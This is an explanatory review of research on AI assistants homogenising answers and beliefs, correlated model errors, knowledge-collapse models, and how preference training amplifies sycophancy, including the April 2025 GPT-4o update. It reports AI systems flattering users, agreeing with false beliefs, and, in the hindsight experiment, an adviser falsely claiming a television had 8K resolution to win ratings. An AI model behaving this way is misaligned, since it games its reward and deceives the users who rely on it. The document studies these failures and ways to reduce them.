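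Researchers have tested some of these steps much more directly than others.

| Step | Where researchers have looked |
|---|---|
| Different models give similar answers | Direct tests of many models |
| People with AI help produce more similar work | Mostly short experiments |
| People come to hold more similar beliefs | Only indirect signs, in what users type |
| Models learn from their users and reinforce what they learned | Mathematical models and simulations |
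| People add less to shared knowledge | A mathematical model, and falling activity on two websites |

### Why it matters even if the answers are good

Suppose that three committee members vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, or about 78%.

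If nine people vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that when voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right.

Now suppose that all nine members ask the same assistant, which is right 85% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but the committee's falls from 90% to 85%, because nobody is left to outvote the assistant when it is wrong. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would improve the committee too, so shared errors have to be weighed against greater accuracy. They also matter only when people pool their judgements, as juries and scientists do; someone who just wants to know how to descale a kettle is better off with the more accurate answer.

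Consulting several assistants may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

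A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. However, Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from what most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed a good deal about many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

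Multiple-choice questions with a known answer avoid that difficulty. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of that gap is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A more worrying result is that the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, they may have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common.

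### How similar the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests from real conversations that had no single right answer. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from two companies both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe some iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

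These scores are less striking than they look, because two answers to one request will resemble each other simply by sharing a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that answers expressing different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, still scored about 0.7. But pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. The river also appeared in about 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models.

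But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knew how often people would make that comparison if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer a few of the requests. They dropped the results because they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, asked models from seven companies and 102 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork. The models' answers were about as original as the people's, but much more like one another. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between two models' answers was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible raised their average distance only to 0.58.

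The models in that experiment are now old, and the comparison is a little unfair because each person drew on different experiences, while every model received the same request with no personal details. A cook who mentions her restaurant and a gardener who mentions his tomatoes may get different ideas from the same model.

The similarity between assistants' answers seems to begin before preference training, which people often blame for it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers were already very alike once developers had taught them to follow instructions, before any preference training. They also took a model that had only learned to predict text and taught it to follow instructions with examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up that comparison, and instead compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.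 Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training reveals and strengthens preferences a model already has. If these preferences come from the text a model first learns to predict, rival companies that start with similar text would get similar models.

### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), judges rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. No writer had a reason to refuse the help, because it improved each story, and the loss of variety was noticeable only to someone who read the stories together.

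*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas came up with ideas more like each other's than people who used a creativity aid without AI. Each person's own list was about as varied as without ChatGPT, so nobody could have noticed the similarity by looking only at their own work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions also produced a less varied set of essays.

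These effects appear while people are using the tool. Two people who submit similar stories because they accepted similar suggestions may still have quite different ideas of their own. The best sign of a lasting effect comes from Kosmyna's study of brain activity during essay writing. Ghosh and colleagues report that the essays of students who had used AI remained more alike even after they stopped using it. That study was small, so prediction 5 has good support for what people write with an assistant but very little for what they think without one.

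*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts from many fields, which found that language models make writing more uniform and less complex but leave its main content unchanged. Some published writing may come straight from assistants, so even if it is becoming more uniform, that is weak evidence about its authors' habits. Speech would be better evidence, because people can't paste a sentence into a conversation. If the words that assistants favour became more common in unscripted talk, people would probably have absorbed them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work on language change by Yakura and colleagues as a possible sign that something like this is already happening in fields that use the models heavily.

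### Could a false belief become locked in?

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she expects rents to fall. Its developer trains the next version partly on what users like her have said, and that version tells her that rents will probably fall. She takes this as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own. She becomes surer and says so in later conversations, which the developer also uses for training.

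Qiu and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in which people try to estimate some quantity. Each person keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence and consults one AI, which learns from what everyone believes. People don't talk to each other. Everyone wrongly treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Whether the group finds the truth depends on

number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI,

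where a weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence arrives. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, it is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so they lock in a false belief. With weights of 0.05 it is 0.25, and they eventually find the truth. Above 1, each round returns more confidence than went into it, so confidence grows faster than the evidence and early mistakes never wash out.

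The result is less alarming than it sounds. A "false" belief here means any estimate that isn't exactly right, so the belief a group locks in could be nearly right. An AI also can't give each of a million users as much weight as it would give each of a hundred. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people check facts and argue with their neighbours.

They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. Over 200 rounds, opinions gathered near one extreme on all four topics. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same model played every part and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority.

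Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages. This variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

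Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It concerns what people typed rather than what they believed, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may still think about it just as much.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a second mathematical model, in which an AI learns from a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it. If the AI in the model updates too quickly, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves what people learn across different circumstances. Replacing several specialised AIs in the model with a single general one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

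### Does reliance on AI use up shared knowledge?

A society could also lose knowledge because people stop producing it. When a programmer works out why her software keeps crashing, she may post the solution for others. If an AI fixes the crash for her, she is just as well off, but she doesn't write the post.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study how AI advice affects people's effort to learn. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain knowledge of their own case and add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but they consider only their own benefit when deciding how hard to try. When an AI gives them good advice about their case, they try less and so add less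 to general knowledge.

General knowledge then shrinks, because old knowledge goes out of date and people add less new knowledge. With less general knowledge to apply, learning about one's own case becomes less worthwhile, so people try even less. If they cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. People may therefore be better off in the long run with a moderately accurate AI than with a highly accurate one. The MIT Stone Center describes the implied policy as a temporary ban on AI agents to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. In the same model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and they don't require making AI less accurate.

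The collapse depends heavily on the basic model's assumptions that knowledge of one's own case is useless without general knowledge and that AI produces no general knowledge. The second assumption is already out of date, and the paper mentions AI's role in designing new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, the total could still fall a long way but no longer reached zero.

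Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next arrives. Nobody in the model learns from a grandmother or studies something just because it interests them. Kallel (2026) also concludes in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that collapse is not guaranteed.

There is some evidence for the first step. Kallel cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But if programmers had already answered most of the missing Stack Overflow questions, little knowledge has been lost. To find out, researchers would need to count how many new and difficult problems people still solve in public.

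### When it is good for people to agree

If a million people give up a false belief about vaccines, opinion becomes less varied and people are better informed. Measures of variety, including the one Qiu and colleagues used, can't distinguish this from a million people adopting the same mistake. Better information also seems to explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence between people who leaned in opposite directions. Uniformity also made printed books easier to correct.

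Assistants may introduce people to opinions they would otherwise avoid. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Lu and colleagues (2025) in which people thought chatbots were less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. This made them less resistant to opposing views from a chatbot. There was also preliminary evidence that hearing the other side from a chatbot reduces hostility towards the people on that side.

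Assistants' tendency to agree with users also works against uniformity, since an assistant that supports everyone's existing opinion can't bring them all to the same one. The two worries probably apply to different questions. If a user has revealed an opinion about immigration, the reply may lean towards it. But she is more likely to get the same answer as everyone else if she asks for a slogan or about a subject she has never considered, so people may become most alike on the matters they have thought about least.

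Tailoring answers to each user could preserve more variety of opinion, but Qiu and colleagues argue that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. The nine committee members would keep their different opinions if each had an assistant that agreed with them. Their majority would still be right about 90% of the time, but only because none of them had learned anything from the assistant.

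## Which training and design choices strengthen or weaken these effects?

Whether an assistant sides with its user, or gives an answer before the user has had time to think, depends largely on its developer's decisions. Developers choose which replies to reward in training, what standing instructions to give the model and what appears on the screen. Different choices could change how assistants affect people, but researchers have tested only some of them on real users.

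### How ratings become a reward

In preference training, developers use raters' choices between pairs of replies to train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to produce a single score instead of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard method assumes that

chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)),

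where e is about 2.72. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices as well as possible. For each pair of replies, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. That penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

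When a student asks for 5/6 − 1/3, an assistant can give the answer, 1/2, or ask her how many sixths make a third. If 73% of raters prefer the answer, it will score about one point higher, and the assistant will learn to give answers. The score does not include the student's mark in next week's exam. A rater who cares about learning might prefer the question, but the score would then reflect the rater's guess about what helps students, because raters never see the exam.

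### How training can amplify agreement

A slight preference for agreeable replies can have a large effect on the finished assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the last step, in which

new chance of a reply is proportional to old chance × e^(strength of training × score).

Imagine that users state a false belief, and that before this step the model agrees with them 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher and the strength is 1, the new share of agreement is

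(0.3 × 2.72) ÷ (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 0.54.

At a strength of 2, agreement is 76%. But if corrections score one point higher, agreement falls to 14% at a strength of 1. The same training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which replies the raters reward. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs before this training, there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the model agreed more often on those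 questions and less often on the others. Companies may use better reward models than the public ones, but the result shows that reward models can favour accuracy on most questions and still favour agreement on many others.

Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when users rate replies to their own questions, since those questions often contain their misconceptions. They have not tested this, but it is a reason to be careful with the thumbs-up buttons in chat programs, which collect this kind of rating.

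### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

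OpenAI combines several signals into one reward, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

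A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can make training start rewarding flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one three points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points.

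The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of others. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good.

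This is OpenAI's own early account, and several things changed at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up data can't be separated out. OpenAI also did not measure how the update affected people's beliefs. The case is stronger evidence about the limits of testing, since the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people can like a model because it flatters them.

Other companies have trained on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user of Meta's chatbot will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. That should limit the damage if users give "Love" reactions to flattery, but the balance again depends on how much weight each reward model gets.

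### Training against sycophancy

Developers could keep the ratings and correct for the bias in them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, where agreeing replies scored one point too high, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at its earlier level of 30% but not reduce it. They prove that their method changes the rest of the model's behaviour less than any other way to keep training from increasing agreement.

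They have not yet trained a model this way. The method needs a program that can detect agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when a user only implies a belief or a reply supports it by leaving things out. A model might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. But Shapira and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, which found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies.

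Sycophancy remained common in at least one 2026 model. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions in which users first state their opinion. With no special instructions, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%, and instructions to be very agreeable raised it to 89.5%. Some agreement is expected because users are sometimes right, but a model's answers should not depend so heavily on who is asking.

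The instructions achieved a good deal without retraining, which supports the view that developers can fix such problems in the product rather than the model. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject that view, arguing that training a model to please will keep undermining the instructions. Ghosh and colleagues cite some evidence for this concern, from research in which models drifted noticeably from an assigned character within about eight turns. Instructions may therefore work well for quick questions but less well in the long conversations that seem to carry the most risk.

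### Rewarding long-term benefit

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode, and could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge the result immediately.

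One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. After several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off thinking honestly about the relationship, but a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark any of them down.

Developers could build a longer-term reward in several ways. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. A harder way is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The hardest is to follow up with users and reward the conversations that left them with less regret or a clearer view of their situation. The easiest method relies on psychologists being right about which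 features matter, so someone would still have to check those features against real outcomes.

Waiting for those outcomes slows training. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, offers a partial solution: a system that predicts users' long-term satisfaction from early signs and updates the prediction as more information arrives. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than systems that used only short-term signs or waited for the final result. But that service could eventually observe the outcome it was predicting, whereas a company that runs an assistant does not normally find out whether a user can still write a good letter alone.

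Even when the outcome is known, it is hard to tell which reply caused it, since a student might exchange 300 messages with an assistant before an exam and also have a good teacher. This matters less if developers use exams to compare whole versions of an assistant instead of scoring individual replies. With about 390 students randomly assigned to each of two versions, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in unaided scores. A trial of this size is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate assistants, and using them for training only after researchers have validated the measures.

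People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, without committing to one philosophical theory. They suggest measuring it with established questionnaires about life satisfaction and with outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These measures can conflict. Someone who learns that his business plan is hopeless has a more accurate belief but may be less satisfied with life. If an employee has an assistant write all her reports, she may make excellent progress at work and regret nothing, but lose the ability to write one herself. A developer who cared about that ability would have to test it separately. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but for the same reason, that would not necessarily protect people's skills.

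Helping the user can also harm someone else. An assistant that makes a user feel better about a quarrel by blaming the other person may do well on every measure of the user's satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues would therefore limit harm to others as well as reward benefit to the user.

Finally, a developer would need to know what happened in people's lives after they closed the program, which many people would rather keep private. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little of this information as possible, and only from people who agree. That protects privacy but biases the sample, because people who answer a follow-up question may be more satisfied, more organised or lonelier than those who ignore it.

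### An experiment with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes of advice instead of waiting for them. They trained small open models to advise shoppers. In the ordinary version, a larger model played the shopper, talked to the adviser, made a choice and rated the advice immediately. In the hindsight version, the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice. As the ordinary training went on, the shoppers' satisfaction rose but their choices got worse. For example, the adviser learned to claim that a television had the 8K resolution a customer required when it did not.

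The researchers then had 200 people shop with one adviser or the other. Each person had a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the advice before and after finding out whether what they had bought met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
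| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the first adviser would have done better on average by buying nothing, which counted as a value of 0. Yet the initial ratings were almost the same for both advisers, so a developer who looked only at those ratings could not have told which adviser was better.

Liang and colleagues chose a shopping task with imaginary purchases, in which the user's goal is clear and the result arrives within minutes. It would be much harder to simulate how a year of help with essays affects someone's writing, because the simulation would have to correctly predict effects that researchers are still trying to measure. Training on hindsight also helped less with sycophancy than with shopping. On a general test where a lower score means less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate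 ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667.

### Attempts, questions and hints

Developers can also change how people use an assistant without changing what they reward in training, for example by having it ask for the user's own attempt first. The best test of this is Zhi and colleagues' experiment with the imaginary city council. Getting the assistant late seemed better than getting it early for people who had 30 minutes, but worse for people who had 10. An assistant that insists on an attempt may therefore help a student who has plenty of time but harm someone on a tight deadline.

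In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to draft two emails before getting help from an assistant, and blocked pasting so that they had to type the drafts themselves. The assistant could then give feedback but not rewrite anything, and people had to ask for feedback at least twice. The accuracy-first version of the assistant led people to expand their drafts more than a mildly sycophantic version did, but the final emails did not differ clearly in quality. Since everyone wrote a draft first, the study can't show whether doing so helped. It does suggest that the assistant's tone matters less when people do the writing.

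An assistant can also ask questions instead of answering them. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports an analysis of the conversations in Rani and colleagues' month-long study of fake news. People tended to be better at judging news on their own afterwards when the assistant had asked focused questions, probed their thinking or guided them through checking the news step by step. They tended to do worse when it had given the answer immediately or mainly presented facts.

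These are only correlations among 67 people. The assistant was responding to what people wrote, so those who were already thinking carefully may have prompted it to ask more questions. In the experiment on faulty logic, people did better with questions than with explanations, which makes it more plausible that the questions themselves helped. Answering questions takes time, though, and someone who lacks the relevant knowledge can't reason their way to it, however good the questions are.

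In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) present a classroom discussion program designed on this principle. In their example, a student writes that shared documents can be confusing, especially big spreadsheets. The program asks whether the confusion comes from sharing the document or from the complexity of spreadsheets. It also maps her claims, so she can see that one has no evidence behind it. She revises her text before other students see it. She can't reply to the program's questions, so she has to answer them in her own writing or ignore them. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested whether students learn more this way.

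The design choice with the best evidence is having the assistant give hints. In the Turkish school trial, hints made the assistant much less harmful to learning, but students who used it still did no better than those who practised alone.

### Uncertainty, sources and several answers

People become surer of themselves when an AI expresses confidence, so an assistant that admitted doubt might make them more careful. This would help only if the assistant tended to express doubt about the answers it got wrong. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and marks 30 as doubtful, and the user checks those 30. If they include 15 of the errors, she catches 15. If the assistant had marked 30 answers at random, she would catch about six with the same amount of checking. If it marked nearly everything as doubtful, she would probably stop paying attention to the warnings.

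Readers can easily ignore links to sources, and both Pew Research Center's browsing records and Melumad and Yun's experiment suggest that most people do. Links still let a determined reader or a journalist catch mistakes, and other readers may benefit if the developer then corrects them.

Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several answers side by side, each from a different *persona*, a character with its own perspective or expertise. They argue that this would make users weigh the answers against each other, which they can't do with a single polished answer. They also hope it would expose people to more points of view. Their paper is a review and a proposal, and doesn't test the design.

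One difficulty with the proposal is that several personas running on a single model may be even less independent than Kohli's nine judges, which were different models but amounted to only about two independent votes. The personas could disagree about values but all repeat the same factual mistake, and a user who saw five of them agree might trust the mistake more. On a question with a known answer, showing a range of views could also make a fringe opinion look respectable. The design seems better suited to questions without a known answer, such as whether to change careers.

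### What the assistant remembers

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations doesn't have to ask a patient about her allergies again, but remembering also gives it more of her opinions to agree with. OpenAI says memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory generally increases it. A simple test would be to switch memory off for a random half of users and compare how often the assistant agrees with users in each half.

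Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode that would follow a user over time and watch for patterns that no single message reveals, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and suggest talking to someone else. This might have helped the people who developed delusions over many weeks. But a company's software would be monitoring people's mental state, and it would sometimes misjudge them.

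### When people avoid the harder option

Several developers now offer a study or learning mode, in which the assistant asks questions and gives hints before giving an answer. Such a mode can help only if students turn it on and leave it on, and people often choose an easier option. In Liu and colleagues' improved fraction experiment, most people who had an assistant mainly asked it for answers, and students in the Tennessee trial seldom used their AI tutor.

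People who do use a more demanding assistant may also dislike it, as Naveed and Fain's participants did. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained both when ChatGPT was too affirming and when a later version seemed cold. Companies that judge a study mode by user satisfaction or by how long people use it may drop one that works.

Liu and colleagues call Socratic assistants and limits on use "band-aids" that might help at the margins, because users will still be tempted to ask for the answer. They want developers to change what assistants are trained to do. They may be right, but their experiments did not compare the two approaches. An assistant trained to hold back help could also lose users to one that doesn't, though a school can decide which version its students use in class.

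### What developers' written rules say

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's summary of an earlier version, the document ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI first, then the businesses that build on its models, then users. One heading is "Seek the truth together". Most of the guidelines are defaults that businesses and users can override.

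*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in that version by level. "Don't be sycophantic", "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" are user-level rules, while expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions are guidelines. So a user can ask for a flattering assistant and get one. This respects the user's choice, but it gives the least protection to people who most want to hear that they are right.

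Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes its purpose in terms of character more than control, and expresses the hope that developers can help AI models "embody the best in humanity". It also acknowledges that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document, so a school or clinic that buys a specialised product would need to ask which principles apply to that product.

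Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. A year later, GPT-5.4-mini still abandoned many correct answers under pressure from simulated users, though Naveed and Fain tested it without the instructions it might have in a finished product. Published rules are still useful because outsiders can test a model against them, and the company can't easily deny that it intended the model to follow them.

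### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

An adult who asks a question usually wants the answer, and may reasonably object if a program makes her struggle for her own good. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously, acknowledging that any measure of well-being includes contested values and that pushing back can become coercive. It can also backfire, since people who feel restricted may resist and stop using the assistant.

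They propose letting users choose the assistant's role, having the assistant explain briefly why it disagrees, and letting users overrule it. They concede that an optional mode would not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen layout can still steer people, and they want someone to audit those choices. But the defaults of today's assistants also steer people, so keeping them isn't neutral either. For a few days after the GPT-4o update, for example, users had a more flattering assistant that they hadn't asked for, because the company had changed how it trained the model.

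Developers can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't mean they may withhold whatever they like. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child's demand for sweets. This strengthens the objection to withholding, because most users are not children and the company is not their parent. Their comparison with a therapist is better, because a patient has agreed to hear unwelcome things and can leave.

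The person's goal seems to matter most. Someone with water coming through the ceiling needs to know where to find the stopcock, and asking what she has already tried would only delay her. But if a student has said she wants to pass an exam without help, an immediate answer may work against her goal. The choice is harder when the assistant has to guess what the person wants. It could offer a hint with the full answer one click away. This would barely slow down an adult in a hurry, but Liu's results suggest that many learners would click straight through to the answer.

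Making the demanding mode optional largely resolves the objection but limits the benefit. The people who turn it on are probably those who already ask for hints, while those who would gain most may never use it. Developers therefore have to weigh giving people what they ask for now against protecting abilities they may want later.

The table sets out how each choice seems to affect people and how good the evidence is.

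| Choice | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding users' approval | Can make an assistant more sycophantic | Good for the mechanism, but several things changed at once in the GPT-4o case |
| Penalising agreement with false beliefs | Should keep training from adding sycophancy | A proof and a test on choosing between replies, but no full training run |
| Rewarding simulated hindsight | Better choices and less regret | One experiment with small models and imaginary purchases |
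| Rewarding long-term well-being | Unknown | A proposal |
| Instructions to put accuracy first | More right answers under pressure, but less satisfied users | Fairly good, for one small model |
| Asking for an attempt first | May help people with time and harm people without it | One experiment, with some uncertain comparisons |
| Questions instead of answers | Probably better judgement afterwards | A correlation among 67 people and one experiment on faulty logic |
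| Hints | Prevent much of the loss from ready answers | Good, from a trial with nearly a thousand students |
| Stated uncertainty | Should help if the doubts match the errors | Indirect |
| Visible sources | Little change for most readers | Fairly good, from browsing records and an experiment |
| Several differing answers | Unknown | A proposal |
| Memory of the user | May make sycophancy worse in some cases | Weak, mainly a remark by OpenAI |
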